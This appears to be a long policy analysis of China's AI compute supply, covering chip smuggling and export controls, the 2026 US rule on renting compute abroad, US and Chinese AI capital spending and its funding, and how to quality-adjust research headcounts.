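Legal imports look small partly because they are measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), which count arithmetic speed but not memory speed. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have fast memory but are weak at arithmetic, so they add only 224,000 H100e. Zakaria thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at answering users' requests.

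In the second article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino works backwards from how much AI people in China use. He estimates that inference keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy at any moment. He assumes inference chips are busy 55% of the time, adds a pool of chips for training, and then assumes only 20% of all the chips China has bought are operating at once.

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

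431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match between the two totals is weak evidence that they are right, although ChinaTalk takes it as a sign that they may be. Corvino's range for the last assumption, 10% to 30%, gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for work and training chips idle between runs. Averaged over a whole year, Corvino's training estimate is equivalent to about 34,000 H100e in constant use, which brings the average number in use to about 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

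The Institute for Progress published a much higher total in October 2026. According to ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post, the think tank estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e and will have 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of the 2027 total on American-designed chips. Rented compute accounts for 1 million of the current total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total. Hindustan Times adds that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of the current supply, or roughly 0.9 million H100e. That leaves about 2.7 million for Chinese chips and legal imports.

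### Why the totals differ

Much of the gap between 2.8 million and 4.6 million comes from timing. ChinaTalk's April count relies mostly on data that stop at the end of 2025, and China has added a lot of compute since. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports a Chinese official count of 2,592 exaFLOP/s of AI compute inside the country in September 2026, up 146% in a year. It doesn't give the numerical precision used. The total equals about 2.6 million H100e if it was measured in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.3 million if it was measured in 8-bit, which an H100 runs twice as fast. Both are below the 3.6 million that IFP's figures imply for chips inside China, though the growth rate is consistent with a rapid rise.

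Whether to include rentals matters as much. Without them, ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI says that 660,000 smuggled H100e were about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The two organisations therefore roughly agree on how much AI compute was inside China at the end of 2025.

The 2.7 million in IFP's estimate is harder to explain. ChinaTalk counted about 1.4 million from the same two sources, and Huawei will add only 0.88 million in all of 2026. Other Chinese designers account for some of the difference. Graphics cards may account for more, if IFP included them. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, says that this year Chinese firms bought over a million Nvidia cards that fall just under the export limits.

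ChinaTalk has also revised its own figures. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, estimates that China rents about 1.2 million H100e and that rentals make up a fifth of its compute, which implies a total of about 6 million. It also finds that data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added 0.7 million H100e between January and October. The tenants are probably Chinese. If they are, China was renting perhaps half a million H100e at the start of the year, and the April estimate of 1 million was too high at the time.

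### How much is smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e of chips were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from diverted chips reported in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. Its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gives 700,000. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two, and the resulting median is close to the higher figure because both distributions have long tails of very high values.

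The known cases of alleged smuggling total nearly 300,000 H100e. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American maker Supermicro and the other involving chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts had not ruled on most of these allegations when Epoch AI published in April, and it allows that none of the missing Megaspeed chips may have reached China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%.

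Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ more on the quality of the chips than on the number. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 378,000, but Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s.

Customs records support estimates of large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the 2025 grey-market price of $23,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 140,000 H100e. Malaysia alone would then account for a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate, although some of the servers may not have held AI chips.

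### Export rules since 2022

Each change in the American rules has affected which chips Chinese customers can buy. The controls of October 2022 restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower connections, and Chinese customers bought about 155,000 H100e of them in a year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the connection-speed test with a performance-density test, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The change ended sales of both chips, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limit.

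The United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. It relented on the H20 in July, but by then China objected to the chip and restricted imports of it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. In January the United States began considering applications to sell China the H200, a chip that is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has much more memory. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and the chips had to pass independent testing in the United States. AI Central reports that Chinese customs officers received orders that month to block the chip. The United States required the chips to stay in China, while China told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, so no sale could meet both rules. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick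 confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

Beijing granted ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent exceptions to its block in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Many H200s are also reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and China could let them in if its shortage gets worse.

### The rule on rented compute

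Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent any Nvidia chip, even in a data centre inside the United States. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a small amount of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

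One H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Tencent's Japanese deal was about 45 times that size. The limit applies across linked data centres, so splitting a large cluster between sites doesn't avoid it. It also covers chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

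China was counting on rented compute for much of its growth in compute. Before the rule, IFP forecast that rentals would provide 1.8 million (43%) of the 4.2 million H100e that China would add by the end of 2027. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, more compute than Huawei will make this year. The Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision.

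Rented chips matter even more for training, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. In April it had doubted that Chinese companies could train large models abroad, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that delay doesn't prevent training and that Chinese limits on exporting user data matter more. 80,000 Hours reports a case that supports the reader's view on delay. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

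Stronger evidence comes from the models. Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six models that four Chinese companies had released since April. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. One of the six is V4-Pro, from the model family that DeepSeek designed to run on Huawei's chips. The group estimates that training V4-Pro took thousands of Blackwells two to three months. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so DeepSeek must have used rented or smuggled chips.

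How much compute the rule removes depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, blocking each 10% of China's rented compute delays the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would require blocking about half. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next short video. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, so a broad reading of the exemption could leave much of the capacity unaffected. ChinaTalk also thinks the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, though it expects the government to clarify this.

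Another part of the rule ends a system under which foreign foundries could themselves clear chips designed by Chinese companies. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, which would have to compete for SMIC's scarce wafers if the pause lasts.

### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies lost access to some foreign capacity before the rule took effect. ChinaTalk reports that in early November Oracle called off a deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, after American officials raised concerns. Nvidia told data centre operators that month to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Bloomberg reports that Asian data centres now have spare capacity.

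Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its Hunyuan models would take longer to train, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. Both companies are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, while smaller laboratories have fewer in reserve. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

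It is too early to blame the rule for the delays so far. Reuters reported Zhipu's delay a week after the rule took effect, when existing providers still had almost three months to apply for licences. American companies were also making distillation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to slow minor updates first, and the loss of rented compute to hurt later, when laboratories start the long training runs for new flagship models.

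Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months. If China lost every rented chip, it would lose a third of its frontier compute, and the American compute advantage would grow 1.5-fold. If each doubling of that advantage adds roughly three months to China's lag, the loss would add a little under two months to the present six and a half. Less distillation could plausibly account for the rest of the increase.

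### Do the controls hold China back or build up Huawei?

Supporters of export controls point to the compute that China would have without them. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output, so Chinese factories can't replace the denied chips soon. Anthropic argues that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and would gain from these measures, but the warnings from Tencent and Alibaba support its claim that a lack of compute is what holds those laboratories back.

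Enforcement also seems to reduce smuggling. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The effect on China's compute was probably smaller, since Chinese companies were renting more and more servers that stayed in Malaysia.

The opposing argument is that the controls give Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI processors until 2023, and analysts expect Chinese makers to have about 80% of the market this year, according to tportal's *Kina pokušava sustići SAD u presudnoj utrci, no ključ drži*, which draws on The Economist. Qingyuan Lin, an analyst at Bernstein, joked that the United States had done more for China's chip industry than the Chinese government had. Huawei's progress also looks faster than supporters of the controls expected.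 IFP wrote in December 2025 that Huawei planned no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. Huawei has since promised the 960DT, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H200, for early 2027.

Market share is weak evidence of substitution, because a Chinese company's share rises when Nvidia's sales stop, even if the company makes no more chips. It is also unclear whether selling more American chips would win the market back. China refused the H200 when it could have bought it, and had been steering companies to Chinese chips while American ones were still available. IFP had predicted that exports would do little to slow China's effort to replace American chips. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing became so determined to replace them only after Washington showed in 2022 that it could cut off the supply. China's refusal of the H200 doesn't rule that out, because it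 came more than three years after the first controls.

The argument about substitution applies mainly to controls on finished chips, which leave Huawei with more customers. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them. In 2026 the limit on production matters more, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Another customer who can't buy from Nvidia raises Huawei's revenue or prices, but not its output. The extra revenue could still pay for research and new factories, and CXMT's expansion could give Huawei the memory to use them by 2028. A ban on finished chips therefore reduces China's compute immediately, while any help it gives Huawei comes years later and depends on whether the controls on memory and machines hold.

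## How much each country spends, and who pays

American companies will spend about $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and Chinese companies about $140 billion, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. Other published ratios range from under 4 to 1 to about 8 to 1 because the estimates cover different companies and different kinds of spending. Private companies provide most of the money in both countries. The Chinese state pays for a larger share than the American government does, and it could pay for much more.

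### What each total counts

Most comparisons use the capital expenditure (capex) of large technology companies. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will spend a combined $764 billion on capex in 2026, 7.5 times the forecast of about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

Late in 2025, Goldman expected China's leading internet companies to spend a little over $70 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That figure already looks too low, because companies have raised their plans since. ByteDance raised its plan from about $23 billion at the start of the year to $70 billion by September, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Alibaba,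 Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year, and in the third quarter Alibaba spent another 50.5 billion yuan and Tencent 81.4 billion.

208 + 50.5 + 81.4 ≈ 340 billion yuan, or about $51 billion

If ByteDance spends its full $70 billion, the four companies will pass $120 billion before anyone counts the other three's fourth quarter.

Two estimates from September include the higher spending plans. The rating agency Moody's, in a report summarised by Caixin Global (2026), expects China's leading technology companies to spend about $140 billion and the six largest American ones to spend more than $785 billion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates Chinese spending at 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion, compared with about $800 billion in the United States. Its survey also covers Huawei, the three state telecoms companies and independent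 data centre operators.

The narrowest gap comes from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. It estimated all AI-related spending in 2026 at about $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. The Chinese total is $160 billion in capex plus $60 billion for training and running models. The American total is so close to the large companies' capex that it probably includes little of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on running their models. The $60 billion may also include rent for servers already counted in China's capex. Without the $60 billion, the ratio is 5.3 to 1, close to the ratios from Moody's and Rhodium.

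| What the estimate counts, 2026 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of five American and four Chinese companies (Goldman Sachs forecasts) | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 to 1 |
| AI infrastructure, including telecoms companies in China (Rhodium Group) | $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8 to 1 |
| Capex of the leading technology companies (Moody's) | $785 billion | $140 billion | 5.6 to 1 |
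| All AI-related spending (China Finance 40 Forum team) | $840 billion | $220 billion | 3.8 to 1 |

Capex is only a rough measure of AI investment. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. American companies also build in other countries. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for both problems by subtracting what the large companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom, adding other companies, and assigning projects to the countries where they are. It estimates AI investment inside the United States at $581 billion, about $200 billion less than the usual capex total. The lower figure is better for measuring the effect on the American economy, but the higher one is more useful for estimating how much compute American companies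 control, because it includes data centres they own abroad, such as Microsoft's in Finland.

The ratio is far larger for private investment in AI companies, which in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1, according to Live Trading News. But these figures leave out most of the money in China, where the internet companies pay for their own data centres and government funds invest in chipmakers.

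### How much of the money buys chips

The production equation uses spending on chips, which is only part of capex. Google publishes the clearest breakdown. In the third quarter, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). AI chips make up most, but not all, of the cost of a server. In China, ByteDance originally planned to spend about $13 billion of its $23 billion for 2026 on AI processors, or 57%, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*.

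If half the capex in each country buys AI chips, the chip budgets are about $400 billion in the United States and $70 billion in China. At the B300's price of $17,600 per H100e, the American budget would buy nearly 23 million H100e. That is plausible, since Nvidia will ship about 23 million worldwide and American companies also buy custom chips.

The Chinese budget would buy about 4 million H100e at early 2026 prices, more than four times what Huawei can make this year. Other Chinese designers and higher prices each account for some of the difference, and Nvidia accounts for much of it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules.

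### Who pays in the United States

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Until recently, their profits easily covered the cost of their data centres. Capital spending took about 40% of their operating cash flow over the past decade and now takes nearly all of it, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September. In the third quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft.

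These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if investors stopped lending. The four companies could keep spending at their average rate for the past year, because their operations still brought in enough to cover it, but they would have little left for dividends. They could not keep up the third-quarter rate for long, let alone reach the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely in 2027.

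To fill the gap, five large American companies raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, according to Rhodium Group. Investors have become less eager to buy the big companies' bonds, placing almost $5 of orders for every dollar issued in February but less than $2 by July. JPMorgan nonetheless expects AI companies to issue $450 billion of investment-grade bonds next year, up from $368 billion this year, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. If credit tightened, the weaker borrowers would have to cut back first. S&P rates Oracle one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

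Shareholders reacted badly to the October results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value, or $500 billion, in a day, and Amazon's shares fell about 7% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Spending was only part of the reason, since both companies had also missed revenue forecasts and Google's search business was slowing. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it beat its forecasts, despite spending $45 billion in the quarter.

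So far the companies have hardly changed their plans. Their combined spending guidance for 2026 slipped from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. Only Microsoft cut its guidance, by $5 billion, which it blamed on outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Amazon and Google both said they would spend much more in 2027. The companies have also signed contracts that would make it expensive to cut spending suddenly. Google has committed to $924 billion in future purchases, and the six largest companies have about $1.2 trillion in data centre leases, most of which have not started. A fall in share prices could therefore take a year or more to reduce the number of chips, but American spending still depends on investors who could change their minds.

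American public money is small by comparison. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over several years, including $39 billion to subsidise factories. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories, with no overall cap, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. All of this support goes to chip factories rather than to buying AI chips for American companies.

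American data centres get public help mainly through state tax breaks. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that typical state incentives are worth $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, or about 3% of its value. The International Energy Agency expects American data centre capacity to grow from 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 100 in 2030, almost 10 gigawatts a year. If every new site received incentives that large, states would be giving up more than $30 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the new data centres will be cheaper ones that do not run AI. Even the full amount is about 4% of what American companies are spending.

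### Who pays in China

China's internet companies are also running out of spare cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion yuan and Tencent's was minus 69 billion, partly because Tencent paid for computing power in advance. The profits that fund this spending come largely from online shopping and advertising, and Chinese households are spending cautiously.

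Unlike their American rivals, these Chinese companies borrow mostly from banks. Rhodium Group's researchers think the companies prefer loans because banks ask for less disclosure and like data centres as collateral. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September. Inside China, Tencent's long-term yuan loans cost about 2.8% a year in 2025, while the five big American cloud companies paid about 4.4% on their bonds. That difference would save only $1.6 billion a year on $100 billion of debt, so the interest rate matters less than how much the banks will lend.

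AI laboratories have few buildings or servers to offer as security, so they rely on selling shares. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Selling shares may be getting harder, since shares in Zhipu and MiniMax have fallen to about a tenth of their peak. Chinese AI models also bring in little revenue, about $10.7 billion a year by Rhodium Group's count, which is less than 8% of the country's AI capex. OpenAI and Anthropic brought in about $105 billion on the same measure, or 13% of American capex. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

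The Chinese state concentrates its AI investment on hardware. Government funds and investment platforms provided 47% of equity investment in Chinese AI chip and server companies from 2023, and banks, mostly state-owned, provided another 14%. Direct government investment made up about 30% of equity investment in AI cloud services. Private investors supplied most of the money for models and applications.

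The Chinese government funds chips mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round, worth about $47.5 billion, is nearly as large as the whole CHIPS Act. Beijing added a 60 billion yuan fund for young AI companies in January 2025 and a 100 billion yuan venture fund later that year. Chan (2026) gives the venture fund's size as $138 billion, ten times as much, but that figure includes money the government hopes to attract from local governments and private investors.

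Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money alongside private money in favoured industries, have 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments. The funds built up that total over two decades and across all industries, and have not collected all of it. Nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related companies up to 2023. A quarter of 7.7 trillion yuan, spread over twenty years, is less than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) a year.

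Local governments distribute much of this money and add their own. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists subsidised computing, state-backed laboratories and pilot zones among local governments' tools. Shenzhen set up a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Local officials often require companies to reinvest in their area, which spreads data centres and factories across more places than investors looking for the best sites would choose.

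The plan that attracted the most attention in 2026 was a national network of data centres costing 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. At least 80% of its chips would be Chinese. Bloomberg reported the plan in June, but officials had given the same figure in January 2025, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). State telecoms companies would run the network, and the government would pay mainly by issuing debt, including very long-term bonds, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*.

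Spread evenly, the plan comes to about $60 billion a year. That equals more than 40% of Rhodium's total for Chinese AI capex in 2026, but some of it is already in that total, because Rhodium counts the telecoms companies' own spending. In 2025, officials also described the 2 trillion yuan as the total investment the project would bring about, which may include private money. The state's share of spending on Chinese AI infrastructure is therefore probably well below 40%, though still several times the American share.

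Leasing companies also carry some of the risk. In the first half of 2026, more than half of new Chinese computing centres involved a finance lease, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it over time. When a heavily indebted operator in Sichuan went bankrupt, 15 leasing companies took losses.

### Shares of GDP and purchasing power

Goldman's figure of $581 billion is 1.8% of American GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The $800 billion that American companies spend at home and abroad equals 2.5% of that GDP. China's GDP in 2026 is roughly 145 trillion yuan, so its 932 billion yuan of AI capex is about 0.6%. The China Finance 40 Forum team's broader totals give shares of 2.6% for the United States and 1.0% for China. As a share of GDP, the United States is spending between two and a half and four times as much as China.

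These shares use market exchange rates. Many goods and services are cheaper in China, so economists often convert at purchasing power parity, the rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. That roughly doubles the dollar value of the Chinese economy as a whole. The same conversion would raise China's AI capex from $139 billion to about $280 billion and cut the American lead to less than 3 to 1.

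That conversion makes sense for builders' wages, land, concrete and engineers' salaries, but not for Nvidia chips, for which Chinese buyers pay at least as many dollars as American buyers. The Carnegie Endowment finds that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost and sells at similar prices worldwide.

A better adjustment covers only the building. Construction costs about 40% less per megawatt in China, so a dollar buys 1.67 times as much building there. If China divides its spending as Google does:

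$139 billion × 65% + $139 billion × 35% × 1.67 ≈ $172 billion

The American lead then falls from 5.8:1 to about 4.7:1. This still overstates China's position, because China must build more to get the same compute from its less efficient chips.

Chinese-made chips fall between the two cases because SMIC pays its engineers Chinese wages, but China imports about $39 billion of chipmaking equipment a year, according to tportal. Spending on imports can also rise faster than the quantity imported. The value of China's imports of integrated circuits and related parts rose 58% in the first seven months of 2026, to $362 billion, while the number of integrated circuits rose only about 8%, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). Most of these circuits were not AI chips, but the memory shortage raised the prices of both AI chips and other chips.

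### How much more each country could spend

Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs. Government programmes have usually been smaller. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.7% of American GDP in 1966, during the Apollo programme. The table converts shares of this size into annual spending at 2026 GDP and market exchange rates.

| Share of GDP | United States | China |
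|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (NASA's peak) | $230 billion | $150 billion |
| 2% (low end of past technology booms) | $650 billion | $430 billion |
| 3% | $970 billion | $650 billion |
| 5% (high end) | $1.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The United States could roughly double its spending and remain within the historical range. Goldman forecasts a smaller increase, with AI investment inside the country rising from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. If the companies' spending abroad grew at the same rate, the total would reach about $1.2 trillion. Reaching that level depends on bond buyers and shareholders. A federal programme as large as Apollo could offset part of a fall in private spending, but each year it would cost more than four times the CHIPS Act's entire budget.

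China spends less on AI than the United States, so it has more room to increase. It could triple its AI spending and still be at the low end of past technology booms. The resources could come from the rest of the economy, since total investment fell in the first seven months of 2026 and AI will account for only 1.5% to 2% of total investment by 2027. If Beijing spent its five-year data centre budget every year, it would cost about 1.4% of GDP and bring China's total AI spending above $400 billion. That would be a large commitment while a weak property market is hurting government revenue, but it would be feasible if the government treated compute as a national emergency.

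Analysts disagree about whether more money would help China much. Rhodium argues that both finance and the chip shortage limit Chinese AI investment, while Wang thinks funding is not the main constraint. They disagree partly because they have different companies in mind. DeepSeek and Zhipu could use more money to rent or buy compute that would otherwise go to richer rivals, but for the country as a whole the chip shortage looks more important. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, though it could afford them.

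In September, Rhodium expected Chinese AI capex to grow another 39% in 2027, to $193 billion. After the American rule on rented compute took effect in November, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, but SMIC cannot expand fast enough to absorb all the money. Tencent's total spending in 2027 may now be lower than in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Alibaba has said it could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Because of the same shortage of chipmaking capacity, most of an extra $290 billion a year from the state would have to go into factories, memory and chipmaking machines before it could buy many more chips.

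## Research headcount and what a quality-adjusted count means

Extra money for factories and machines achieves more if a country's engineers can improve them. In the best-known count, China publishes more than twice as many papers on chips as the United States. That does not mean it has twice the research effort, because researchers differ in skill, equipment and experience, and companies keep much of their most valuable work secret. A quality-adjusted count tries to correct for this by weighting each researcher by estimated productivity. Even a real lead on that count usually speeds up progress less than proportionally.

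### From a headcount to research effort

Huawei reported about 113,000 research and development staff in 2024, about four times as many as Nvidia's 27,100. Many of Huawei's engineers work on phones, cars and telecoms networks, so the totals are a poor measure of research effort on AI chips. In a headcount, a new graduate also counts the same as an engineer who has brought several generations of chips into production.

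Researchers may differ greatly in productivity. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight acquaintances, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare two versions of their company, one in which everyone was as good as its best researcher and one in which everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first. The sample is tiny, and the respondents work on AI rather than chips, but even half that gap would make a plain headcount a poor guide to research effort.

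A quality-adjusted count adds up the groups of researchers after weighting each one:

E = Σ qᵢnᵢ

A quality-adjusted count measures research effort as E = Σ nᵢqᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of people in group i and qᵢ is their productivity compared with a reference researcher, whose weight is 1. If Country A has 10,000 researchers at weight 1.0 and Country B has 20,000 at weight 0.4, Country A's research effort equals that of 10,000 reference researchers and Country B's equals that of 8,000.

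A: 10,000 × 1.0 = 10,000

B: 20,000 × 0.4 = 8,000

Country A has half as many researchers as Country B but 25% more quality-adjusted research effort. B would be ahead if its researchers' quality weight were above 0.5. Which country leads therefore depends on this weight, which nobody can observe directly, and each way of estimating it has its own bias.

### Where the weights come from

Economists most often use pay to adjust a research headcount for quality. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides research spending, including spending on equipment, by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. If a laboratory takes on weaker people as it grows, it pays them less and they add less to the count. The paper uses the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage for companies all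 over the world.

Dividing research spending by a single wage works well for tracking one industry over time but badly for comparing countries. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each spend $1 billion, and a skilled engineer costs $200,000 in the United States and $80,000 in China. Dividing by the American wage gives both laboratories 5,000 effective researchers, while dividing by local wages gives the Chinese one 12,500. Using the American wage assumes that Chinese engineers are less productive in proportion to their lower pay, while using local wages assumes that engineers are equally productive in both countries.

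Nvidia spent about $476,000 per research employee in the year to January 2025, and Huawei spent about $221,000 in 2024. Weighting researchers by this spending would count a Huawei researcher as 0.46 of an Nvidia researcher. But part of the gap exists because labor is cheaper in China, and part comes from the value of Nvidia's shares, which it uses to pay its staff. Neither part measures the quality of the researchers.

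Citations are a more direct measure, because they show that other researchers found a piece of work useful. They suit university science better than manufacturing, where a company that finds a way to raise its yield has good reason not to publish it. Patents cover more industrial work, but the number a company files depends on its legal strategy and government incentives as well as its inventions. Patent categories can also mislead. Under the classification Bloom and colleagues use, semiconductors fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010, though Intel was still a chip company.

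Degrees are easy to count and give an early indication of how many researchers a country will have. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States. But degree counts don't show what graduates went on to do, or in which country. Years of experience better indicate who can run a chip factory, but few companies publish them, and ten years on an old process may be less valuable than three on a new one.

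Some comparisons count only the top tier, such as the most-cited tenth of papers. That makes sense if a few people produce most of the breakthroughs, but the result can change a great deal with the cut-off. Top-tier counts are probably more useful for chip design and AI research than for manufacturing, because a factory needs thousands of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

### The research equation

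Doubling research effort does not usually double the rate of progress. Economists describe the relationship with an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = α · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

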